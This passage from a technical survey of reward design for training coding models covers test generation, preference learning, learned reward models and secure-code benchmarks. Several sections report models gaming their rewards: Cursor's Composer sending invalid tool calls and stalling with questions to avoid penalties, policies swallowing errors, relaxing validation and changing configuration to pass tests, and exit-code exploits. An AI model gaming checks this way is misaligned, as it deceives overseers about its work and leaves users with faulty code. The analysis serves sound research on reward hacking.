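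Half of the tester's reward is the share of its five tests that are valid, which means that they run, don't repeat one another and predict the right answer. The other half is higher when the program fails more of the tests. To keep difficulty from slipping, the software stores tests that earlier programs failed and compares the pass rates on old and new ones:

difficulty = (pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1) / 2

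Suppose four of the five tests are valid, and the program passes 50% of the old tests and 25% of the new ones. The difficulty is 0.625, and the tester's reward is the average of 0.8 and 0.625, or about 0.71. The coder's reward is the average of its two pass rates, or 0.375.

With Qwen coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Code-A1 outperformed training on human-written tests. It also outperformed a single model that wrote both the programs and the tests, but wrote the tests without seeing the programs. The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 15.29 on a combined measure of test writing, compared with 14.72 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

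Unlike CURE, this method needs a reference solution for every problem. The software runs each generated input through the reference and replaces the tester's predicted answer with the reference's if they differ. The coder and tester therefore cannot agree on a wrong answer unless the reference gives it too. But if the reference wrongly counts overlapping copies of "aba", three becomes the expected answer and every correct program fails.

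Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, try to save the cost of running tests. Their model reads the source code, the existing tests and one new test, and predicts three things about the new test:

- whether the test suite still compiles and runs
- whether the test runs lines of code that no earlier test ran, which raises *coverage*
- whether it catches more *mutants*, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate error

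For example, a mutant of `second_largest` might have `n <= best` instead of `n < best`. It returns 5 for the list `[5, 5, 3]`, where the correct answer is 3, so a test with this list catches it.

The training labels came from running 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go. The model's F1 score averaged 0.69 over the three predictions, so it makes a fair number of mistakes. One use Bruches and colleagues have in mind is to reward a tester based on these predictions. With nobody running the tests, the tester could learn to write ones that the predictor overrates. Even perfect predictions would not establish that the expected answers are right, because the labels treat any test that runs without errors on the existing code as correct, including one that records a bug as the expected behaviour.

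### How much "well-written" assumes

Even a well-written test suite can pass an incorrect program for almost any task. The suite contains a finite number of inputs, and a program that stores the right answers for exactly those inputs passes while being wrong everywhere else. Such a program is hard for the model to write if the tests are hidden, so a well-written suite is then more reliable. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, but only a 0.2% chance of passing 600.

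That calculation assumes that the tests resemble the inputs on which the program fails. Even a million randomly chosen ordinary archives would not reveal the flaw in `unpack`. An archive with `../../` in a file name almost never occurs unless somebody builds one on purpose, so whoever writes the tests has to think of including one.

The usual measures of test quality would not help the author think of a test with the crafted archive. Bruches and colleagues call a test well-written and useful if it runs correctly and raises coverage or catches more mutants. *Establishing Best Practices* also recommends measuring coverage. But the first test of `unpack` already runs every line of the function, so coverage is complete. Mutation tools alter existing code, while the problem with `unpack` is a missing check. Under the definition that Bruches and colleagues use, a test with the crafted archive would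 even count as incorrect, because it fails on the existing code.

The request given to a model does not always specify what correct code should do. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, often after long discussions that the model never sees. Such tests can serve the project well and still be unfair to a model that knows only the issue. Adding more tests would not fix this, because the request would still lack the necessary information.

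Finally, the software that runs the tests has to be sound. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short example that gives a reward of 1 whenever the test process reports success, and warns that real systems need a hardened sandbox. In the example, a program could earn that reward by exiting with a success code before any test ran. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, guards against such exploits by giving zero if fewer tests run than expected and by keeping the expected outputs where the agent's code cannot read them.

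Some tasks come close to meeting all these conditions. In one set of Xiaomi's security exercises, the model has to find an input that triggers a known bug in a program. The request names the type of error and the function in which the crash must occur, and the reward depends on whether the crash matches both. Because the request and the check come from the same crash report, they always require the same thing. A request such as "unpack the uploaded archive into the given folder" has no such report, so somebody has to decide what it includes before anyone can write a complete test.

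## Human preferences and learned judges of code

Tests show little about how easy code is to read or change, or about whether a patch does more than it should. Suppose a user reports that `unpack` crashes on archives with subfolders, and two agents each submit a patch. Patch A adds the one line that creates missing parent folders. Patch B adds the same line but also renames half the variables, adds an option nobody asked for, and wraps the loop in a handler that ignores every error. Both pass all three tests. If the disk fills up halfway through an archive, patch A stops with an error message, while patch B silently loses the remaining files.

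Tests also don't reliably show whether the agent understood the request. Someone who asks for a "simpler" upload page may want fewer buttons or less code, and a test written for one reading would reject a good answer to the other. For qualities that tests check poorly, developers collect *preference pairs*, which are labelled pairs of answers.

### Turning a choice into a number

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a score r and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other:

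P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If patch A scores 2.0 and patch B scores 0.5, the model predicts that 82% of reviewers will choose A. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to produce such scores. For each pair, training lowers −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the reviewer's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the reviewer chose A and 1.70 if the reviewer chose B. The update changes the scores much more when the reviewer chose B.

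Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would fit the data equally well. The scores also don't show when reviewers disagree. If half the reviewers strongly prefer short code and the other half strongly prefer code with many comments, the two versions get equal scores, just as they would if no reviewer had a preference.

Developers can use the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, but Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective described earlier, a reward minus β times the penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives:

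r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Suppose the starting model gives patch A a log-probability of −12 and patch B, which is longer, −30. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms in the formula are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some updates, A's log-probability has risen to −11 and B's has fallen to −33, changes of +1 and −3, which differ by 4. With β at 0.1, the loss is now −log σ(0.4), or 0.51.

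The loss would also be 0.51 if A had fallen to −14 and B to −36, because the changes of −2 and −6 also differ by 4. Training would then have made the preferred patch about seven times less likely. DPO therefore teaches the model which of two answers is better but doesn't guarantee that the model will write the better one more often.

### Comparisons and votes

The simplest way to get labels is to pay people to compare answers. This is expensive for code because the raters need to know the programming language and should ideally run both programs. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) presents a benchmark of 1,364 comparisons that includes preferences from 18 annotators. Its labels for correctness, efficiency and security come from objective checks.

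Arenas attract unpaid voters by offering free access to models. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an arena that also runs the code. Users can interact with the resulting web page or game, edit the program and run it again before they vote. The site shows both results at the same time so that a model's speed does not influence the vote. Voters can choose either answer, a tie or "both bad", and can also rate aspects such as correctness and maintainability.

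In five months the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. Zhuo and colleagues removed conversations with a single turn or no running code, which left 4,731 votes. They used these votes to rank ten models with the Bradley–Terry formula. The ranking treats "both bad" as a tie, so two broken programs count the same as two equally good ones.

The six common kinds of request included web design, games, diagrams and creative coding. These produce something to look at, which makes voting easier but also means that voters mostly judge what appears on the screen. In the paper's example, a gallery website, both programs look reasonable as text, and voters have to run them to see that one produces a much better page. They still would not see whether the page handles a hostile upload safely.

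### What programmers accept in their editors

Companies that make code editors have a larger source of labels, because their users accept or reject suggestions all day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company behind the editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model this way. The model handles over 400 million requests per day and can show a suggestion or stay silent. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

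0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor sends each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Most of the benefit would then be fewer interruptions rather than a larger number of useful suggestions.

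These labels are rough. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of the method, the software records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. It therefore counts a long suggestion as rejected if the programmer is still reading it after 10 seconds, and counts a suggestion as accepted even if the programmer deletes it a minute later.

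In March 2026, Cursor reported using the same approach for its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are the company's own figures, and it did not publish the reward formula.

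The model also learned to avoid bad scores. At first the software discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer started to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply until the team changed the reward formula.

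Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done and will complain. This is plausible for faults that users notice. But a user who does not see that `unpack` lacks a path check will keep the edit without complaining, and the model will be rewarded for it.

### Whether raters notice faults

Zhuo and colleagues cite studies going back to 1990 which found that people often misjudge whether a program is correct when they only read it. Running the program helps them. Zhuo and colleagues also tested models that act as judges, and most of these agreed with the human votes more often when given execution results, such as screenshots.

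Running a program on ordinary inputs does not reveal most vulnerabilities. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found vulnerabilities in every automation script that three AI platforms wrote, and argues that a non-expert reading the code would not see them. That seems likely, but the study did not test any readers.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested five models on real vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, asking whether each function contained a vulnerability. In 72% to 97% of the pairs, a model gave the same answer for both versions. The paper also compared how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", which almost always differs a little between the two versions. This ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 34% to 58% of pairs, when guessing would achieve 50%. At least one of the five,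 DeepSeek-Coder 33B, is an old model, so current ones may do better. But a developer who lets a model choose the winner of each preference pair should not assume that it chooses the secure program.

### Letting tests or a model pick the winner

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so many projects build preference pairs without it. In 2024, CodeDPO and PLUM used test results to choose the better response in each pair, while CodeUltraFeedback used a judge model. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* builds pairs from code commits and from revisions that follow a model's criticism. Judges trained on these pairs were up to 28.8% more accurate and matched the performance of models six to nine times their size.

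An advantage of pairs chosen by tests over test-filtered fine-tuning is that they use the failed programs. But they add no information beyond the test results, so DPO on them can favour the unsafe `unpack` over a version with a faulty path check, just as test rewards can.

A judge model can assess readability and style, and it can compare code that does not run. Masud and colleagues describe aiXcoder-7B-v2, a code-completion model whose developers used DPO on pairs derived from reference code because unfinished fragments usually have no tests. They warn that such training needs checks on real tasks, since a learned preference can drift from what it is supposed to measure.

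### Reward models that predict test results

A reward model trained on test-labelled pairs can score programs for which no tests exist. AceCoder (2025) counts a program as good if it passes more than 80% of its tests, and requires a minimum gap between the two pass rates in a pair. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, are stricter. They built their reward model in four steps:

1. Train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 24,000 contest problems from a collection called DeepCoder, which has carefully checked tests.
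2. Save the programs it writes along the way, leaving out the first 100 of the 250 training steps, and pair programs that pass every test with programs that fail at least one. This gave 52,574 pairs.
3. Add about 30% more examples in which the worse program answers a different problem, so that good code for the wrong task gets a low score.
4. Train an existing general-purpose reward model, Skywork, on the result with the Bradley–Terry loss.

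When this model is used as a reward, a response without valid code could score higher than a real attempt, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. So Zhu and colleagues give 0 to any response that lacks a single, complete block of code with valid syntax. They convert every other score z to ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. A score of 4 becomes 4.02 and −3 becomes 0.05.

They then trained fresh Qwen models with GRPO, using all-or-nothing test rewards or CodeScaler's scores. The table gives the average pass@1 over four benchmarks of Python and contest problems. The tests for the KodCode and rStarCoder problems are machine-generated.

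| Training problems | 8B, test rewards | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, test rewards | 14B, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| DeepCoder | 37.0% | 38.6% | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| KodCode | 33.5% | 35.3% | 37.7% | 39.4% |
| rStarCoder | 35.4% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 40.6% |

CodeScaler was ahead in every row and in 21 of the 24 benchmark results behind these averages. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain, because most gains are small and the results do not include repeated training runs.

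### How far CodeScaler beats the tests

The result at first seems odd because CodeScaler learned from DeepCoder's tests and predicts their results imperfectly. When Zhu and colleagues compared a passing program with a failing one, CodeScaler scored the passing one higher 87.9% of the time. The tests get this right every time by definition, so it is hard to see how CodeScaler could beat test rewards on DeepCoder by recognising passing programs better.

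Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's results to its finer scores. When every program in a group fails, the model learns nothing from test rewards, but CodeScaler still ranks the programs. This explanation fits the mathematics of GRPO, but they did not test it separately, for example by using CodeScaler only for groups whose test rewards are all equal.

CodeScaler also had the advantage of starting from the Skywork model and incorporating what an earlier training run learned on the same DeepCoder problems. The run with test rewards had neither. A fairer comparison would give that run the computing time spent on building CodeScaler.

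On the other two sets of problems, CodeScaler probably benefits from being trained on better tests. In one rStarCoder problem, the input can be as large as 30, but the machine-made tests stop at 9, so a program that would take far too long on larger inputs passes. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of their reward model on KodCode, whose tests are also machine-made, and used it for training on rStarCoder. With a reward model that had itself learned from weak tests, the advantage over using tests directly largely disappeared. The model trained this way scored 28.2% on CodeContests and 11.6% on Codeforces, compared with 29.4% and 13.2% for training with rStarCoder's own tests, though it was half a point better on LiveCodeBench.

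Other reward models did worse than tests. With DeepCoder's problems, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 29.3% using Skywork and 33.2% using AceCoder's reward model, compared with 37.0% using test rewards. Adding the rules for invalid code to Skywork raised the average to about 32%, so the new preference pairs account for most of CodeScaler's lead over Skywork. Strict labels helped slightly, as the average fell from 38.6% to 37.9% when Zhu and colleagues also counted programs that passed over 70% of their tests as good.

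The paper's largest gain, 14.6 points "without requiring any test cases", came from training on the DeepCoder problems plus 20,000 new ones that GPT-4o wrote. CodeScaler had already gained 13.6 points from the DeepCoder problems alone, so the new problems added one point. The training run used no tests, but the reward model's labels came from the tests for 24,000 of those 44,000 problems.

CodeScaler is also biased towards longer programs. Among the programs it ranked first in their group, the wrong ones were 28% longer than the correct ones. In one example, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong one of 661 characters scored 7.53. A policy could learn to exploit this by padding its code. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues extended one run from 250 to 650 steps. Both the score and the real pass rate kept rising, which is reassuring for contest problems of this kind.

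The most practical use may be choosing between finished programs. With eight candidates per problem, CodeScaler picked about as well as CURE, the method described earlier that writes and runs its own tests. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem, compared with 3.20 for CURE.

### Grading the solutions that pass

Reward models like CodeScaler predict whether code works, but Xiaomi uses tests to check this when training MiMo-V2.6, and uses graders to distinguish between solutions that pass. The graders are language-model agents that can read the repository and the steps the policy took. Xiaomi uses one of two grading methods, depending on the task.

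For some tasks that the model usually solves, an agent first studies several earlier attempts and writes a list of criteria, or *rubric*, for that task. Part of the rubric concerns the solution, such as whether it handles unusual inputs and fits the surrounding code. The rest concerns behaviour, such as whether the model gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes. During training, a grader scores each new rollout on both parts, and the software multiplies the scores by the test reward:

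R = R_test × S_solution × S_behaviour

Suppose patch A gets 0.9 for the solution and 0.8 for behaviour, and patch B gets 0.5 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.72 and 0.40. A well-written patch that fails the tests gets 0. When every patch in a group passes, the rewards still differ, so the model can learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. If patch B falls below its group's average, training makes it less likely even though it passed.

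This method could also favour the safe `unpack` if the rubric requires file names to stay inside the folder. Xiaomi's rubric-writing agent may include a requirement that none of the earlier attempts met, if the task supports it. Somebody or something still has to think of the crafted archive, but it no longer has to be the test writer.

For the remaining coding tasks, the grader looks at all rollouts in a group together, provided that some passed and some failed. It ranks the passing ones by five criteria: a suitable approach, precise work without unnecessary fallbacks, no more changes than needed, no side effects outside the task, and respect for the project's conventions. Each passing rollout then gets a quality factor f between 0 and 1, and the software moves advantage from the poorer passing solutions to the better ones:

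A′ = λ · f · A, where λ = (sum of A over passing rollouts) / (sum of f · A over passing rollouts)

Here A is the reward minus the group's mean. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. Two of the passing patches are clean and get a factor of 1, and two swallow errors and get 0.5. Then λ is 2 / 1.5, or 1.33:

| Rollouts | Advantage before | Factor | Advantage after |
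|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean passes | +0.50 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Two passes that swallow errors | +0.50 | 0.5 | +0.33 |
| Four failures | −0.50 | none | −0.50 |

The passing rollouts still share a total of 2. Without λ, that total would shrink to 1.5 while the failures kept their full weight. Xiaomi found that too much negative weight can make the policy's outputs increasingly random. In practice, Xiaomi caps λ and then subtracts the group's mean again. Unlike the rubric method, this method never turns a pass into a negative example. The same grader also looks for solutions copied from a published fix, which count as failures.

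This second method is the grading that kept the number of turns stable in the coding-only run described earlier. Xiaomi also compared patches written with and without this grading from a maintainer's point of view. Without it, the policy increasingly added code that made a pass more likely but went beyond the task. It caught exceptions and ignored them, relaxed input validation, added branches for compatibility problems that might not exist, and changed configuration to suit the tests. With grading, its patches tended to be smaller and stay within the request.

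The finding comes from comparing single runs, and Xiaomi describes these habits without counting them. But test rewards could plausibly produce them. For example, if a faulty path check makes `unpack` fail test 2, the quickest way to pass is to delete the check, which is a form of relaxed validation.

### Multiplying or adding the scores

In Xiaomi's rubric method, a failed test makes the whole reward zero, an arrangement known as *gating*. The alternative is a weighted sum, in which a quality score adds to the reward whether or not the code passes. PPOCoder, for example, adds points for resembling a reference solution. With a test reward of 0 or 1 and a quality score between 0 and 1, the two approaches compare as follows:

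| Program | Test reward | Quality | Product | Sum, quality weighted 0.5 | Sum, quality weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but passes | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| Elegant but fails | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Clumsy and fails | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If the elegance score is added to the test result with a weight of 2, an elegant program that fails can score higher than a clumsy one that passes. A weight below 1 prevents this, but GRPO can still reward elegance in place of correctness when every program in a group fails, because the most elegant one gets a positive advantage. The same happens under graded test rewards to a program that runs but fails its tests. If the two scores are multiplied instead, every program in a failing group gets 0, and the group has no effect on training.

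Masud and colleagues advise against sums in which a quality score can make up for failed tests, but found that fixed sums are common in published work. They cite Posterior-GRPO as an example of gating, since it rewards good reasoning only when the resulting program passes its tests.

Gating also has a drawback, because it relies entirely on the tests to separate good code from bad. A correct and well-written patch that fails an unfair test gets zero, whatever its quality score. Gating also prevents the model from learning from near misses, which may be partly why CodeScaler did well without it.

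Multiplying scores can be harsh on plain but correct code. A passing solution that scores 0.3 for both solution and behaviour gets 0.09, hardly more than a failure. Moving advantage between passing solutions avoids this, but it can only use differences within the group. If every passing version of `unpack` lacks the path check, the grader can mark them all down for it, but λ restores the total, so each keeps the advantage it had before.

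## How secure is code that passes its tests

Current coding agents usually write code that works but contains a security flaw when the task leaves room for one and the request does not mention security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks and gave them to six frontier agents. Depending on the model, the code passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The *joint pass rate*, the share of tasks in which the code passed both the functional and the security tests, was only 16.4% to 25.1%.

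### Analysers, judges and attacks

A static analyser checks code for patterns that suggest faults, without running it. This takes little compute, but the analyser can miss faults that don't fit its patterns. Suppose a website should redirect visitors only to addresses at `example.com`. One rule in CodeQL, a widely used analyser, looks for programs that check the address with a substring search or a similar shortcut. The rule misses a program that splits the address at its dots and compares the last two pieces with `example.com`, even though `http://attack.com/#a.example.com` passes that program's check and takes the visitor to `attack.com`. Analysers also flag safe code that resembles a known mistake.

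A model judge can consider the purpose of the code, but it also makes errors. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) used DualGauge, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the test results. In two tasks, the code did not run under the tests, but GPT-4o marked every security test as passed after only reading the code. In another test, the program was supposed to refuse a request for the Fibonacci number at position 10¹⁵. One version ran until the software stopped it after 60 seconds, and GPT-4o marked that as a pass too.

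The third method is to attack the running program. For the archive function, a test would upload the crafted archive and look for a file outside the folder. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) grades web server programs this way, using attacks that experts wrote. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, but a failed one is weak evidence that it is secure, because a different attack might have worked. The share of programs that survive is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure.

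A security test may also pass vulnerable code because it never attempts an attack. Wu and colleagues took most of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection, CVE-Factory, and found that many of its tests only searched the source code for a keyword or an error message, so a vulnerable program could pass by including the right comment. Five security experts therefore rewrote the tests with a model's help. As a control, the team pasted the lines of each repair into the vulnerable program as comments and required the new tests to reject the result.

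### Why security alone is a poor score

A program that does nothing can pass every security test. If `unpack` did nothing, for example, no archive could write outside the folder. Wu and colleagues found this problem while checking their tasks. In a few of them, the service could not start without the missing code, so the untouched project passed all the security tests. They dropped those tasks. They also made the functional tests and the attacks enter the program through the same routes, so that an agent that disabled a risky feature would lose the functional score as well. Only 40 of 2,700 attempts passed the security tests without also passing the functional ones.

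A program that rejects too many valid inputs is a milder case of the same problem, but harder to spot. It may block the attack only because it rejects most inputs.

### Building the 450 tasks

Wu and colleagues made each task in five steps:

1. Start from a project with a known vulnerability and its repair. Of the 150 scenarios, 115 are publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and the experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code.
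2. Write functional tests and attacks. The vulnerable version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both.
3. Remove code at one of three sizes: the affected functions (155 lines on average), the affected files (1,782 lines) or a larger part of the repository (4,120 lines).
4. Write a specification of what the missing code should do. It gives no security advice and has to be true of both versions.
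5. Let the agent write the code, with up to 500 turns and no network access, then run the hidden tests.

One specification describes a service that attaches disks using the system's `mount` command, with the paths taken from stored fields, but leaves out how to start the command. Four of the agents passed the paths as a list of separate arguments. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the command and paths into one string and passed it to the shell, so if a stored path contains a semicolon and a second command, the server runs that command too. All six versions passed the functional tests.

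The full results follow. The third column counts only the programs that worked, and the last gives the share of scenarios in which the model passed both kinds of test at all three sizes.

| Model | Functional | Joint | Secure among working programs | Joint at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
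| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Kimi-K3 has the highest functional score but the lowest joint score, so a model's functional score is a poor guide to its joint score. The order of the top two models means little, because they are only two tasks apart and each model attempted each task once.

The last column suggests that whether a model writes secure code often depends on how the task is presented. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 of the 150 scenarios at one or more sizes, but only 18 at all three. The models also succeed on different tasks. At least one of the six solved 198 of the 450 tasks securely, while all six solved only 19. A second model reviewing the first one's code might therefore catch many flaws, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

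Every task is built around a place where a programmer once made a security mistake, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary agent code is vulnerable. Wu and colleagues also chose the hardest public vulnerabilities in each language, ranked by the size of the repair and of the repository, while covering all the types of weakness. The six models do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any Gemini model, so the best current agent may do better. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and specifications, but its score was middling, so there is no sign that it benefited.

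### Larger tasks and more turns

Averaged over the six models, the joint pass rate barely changed between single functions and repository tasks, going from 21.7% to 22.7%, while the functional pass rate fell from 93% to 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate improved most, from 20.0% to 30.7%. Wu and colleagues write that the joint rate is flat or rising for every model, but their figures show DeepSeek-V4-Pro falling from 22.7% to 16.0%, mainly because more of its large programs did not work.

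They suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the vulnerable original because the surrounding code was written to fit it, while an agent that builds the whole module chooses its own checks. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. When the experts read 20 failed attempts per model, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also often rewrote the published project from memory, including its vulnerability.

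Taking more turns did not help much either. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and had the highest joint rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many. For most models, secure solutions took about as many turns as vulnerable ones. This compares only what the agents chose to do, so it does not rule out that spending extra turns attacking their own code would help.

Kimi-K3's work on one task shows how agents spend time on ordinary faults instead of attacks. It rebuilt a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive and wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which tried a hostile file. It also fixed a bug that would have counted a corrupt archive as a successful import. But it read the settings with a library function that, by default, also creates any program object the file names. All four hidden attacks succeeded in using this to make the server do something,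 such as create a file.

### Policies that nobody wrote down

The joint pass rate varies a great deal with the kind of weakness. These figures combine all six models:

| Weakness | Scenarios | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and uploaded files | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
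| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The last two rows amount to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144.

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where the defence comes from. Careful programmers often prevent memory errors with a check they would write anyway. In one image library, the code follows a chain of references, and the vulnerable version crashed when the list of references was empty. Five models wrote a loop that handles an empty list, and Qwen3.8-Max's record shows no sign of reasoning about security.

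The agent can avoid the weaknesses at the bottom only if it knows a policy that appears nowhere in the code. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something it should not. LocalAI, a program for running language models, lets users supply the address of a model catalogue, and an address beginning with `file://` made the server read its own disk. The fix is to check that the file is inside the models folder, much like the check missing from `unpack`, but all six agents left this check out.

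A hidden policy does not seem to explain all of the results. The agents avoided operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts, but avoided code injection, where the program runs a user's input as code, in only 4.9%.

### SusVibes and BaxBench

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, which also tests agents on features that programmers once implemented with a vulnerability. Its 186 tasks come from Python projects. Zhao and colleagues call the joint pass rate "SecPass", but Wu and colleagues use that name for passing the security tests alone, so the two sets of SecPass scores are not directly comparable.

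One task is a password-checking function in the web framework Django. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every login takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could use the timing difference to find out which usernames exist.

With the agent software SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests in 57.0% of tasks and both the functional and security tests in 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly higher joint rate of 12.9%. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has tested models newer than these 2025 ones on an earlier version of the benchmark with 200 tasks. In its June 2026 results, described in *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), the best combination was the editor Cursor with GPT-5.5, at 84.9% functional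 and 24.0% joint. The same model scored 62.6% and 22.4% in the Codex harness, so the choice of harness affected the functional rate far more than the joint rate.

Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* estimates that the scores are uncertain by two to three points. Models may also have memorized the published fixes. After Compagna removed solutions that agents had evidently copied or remembered and corrected some scoring errors, Claude Opus 4.8's joint rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Memorization raised scores here, whereas in the Last Secure Code Benchmark it often led models to reproduce the vulnerable version.

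Results on BaxBench are much better. It has 28 descriptions of small web server applications, each to be implemented in 14 combinations of language and framework. On its leaderboard, as Farinha read it in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the functional tests on 86.2% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 56.1%, with no mention of security in the prompt. One reason is probably that the tests cover less, with one to four security tests per application and 13 types of weakness in all. The applications are also written from scratch rather than drawn from a list of hard repairs. An agent's joint pass rate evidently depends on the choice of tasks at least as much as on the agent.

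### What a reminder gains and costs

Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that is "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The table compares their results with those from reminders in the other two benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues had already included a general reminder in their main runs, so their figures measure the effect of adding a more specific one.

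| Benchmark and model | Addition to the prompt | Functional | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | general sentence | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| the same, Qwen3.8-Max | general sentence | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| the same, GLM-5.3 | general sentence | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| the same, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | general sentence | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
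| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | general reminder | 86.2% → 84.7% | 56.1% → 66.1% |
| the same | list of the tested weaknesses | 86.2% → 80.9% | 56.1% → 68.6% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | the tested type of weakness | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| the same | agent first picks likely weaknesses | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |

A general reminder about security is worth including. It barely reduces how often the code works, and it raised security results by 15 points or more for three of the four models Wu and colleagues tested. But even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs failed the security tests, and the results for information exposure and request forgery stayed close to zero.

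More specific advice added little beyond this and reduced functional correctness more. In SusVibes, the gain from naming the weakness was about six tasks. When Claude 4 Sonnet had to pick the likely weaknesses itself, it named about seven types per task, although most tasks have only one, and it often still missed the right one. Some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected part of the request.

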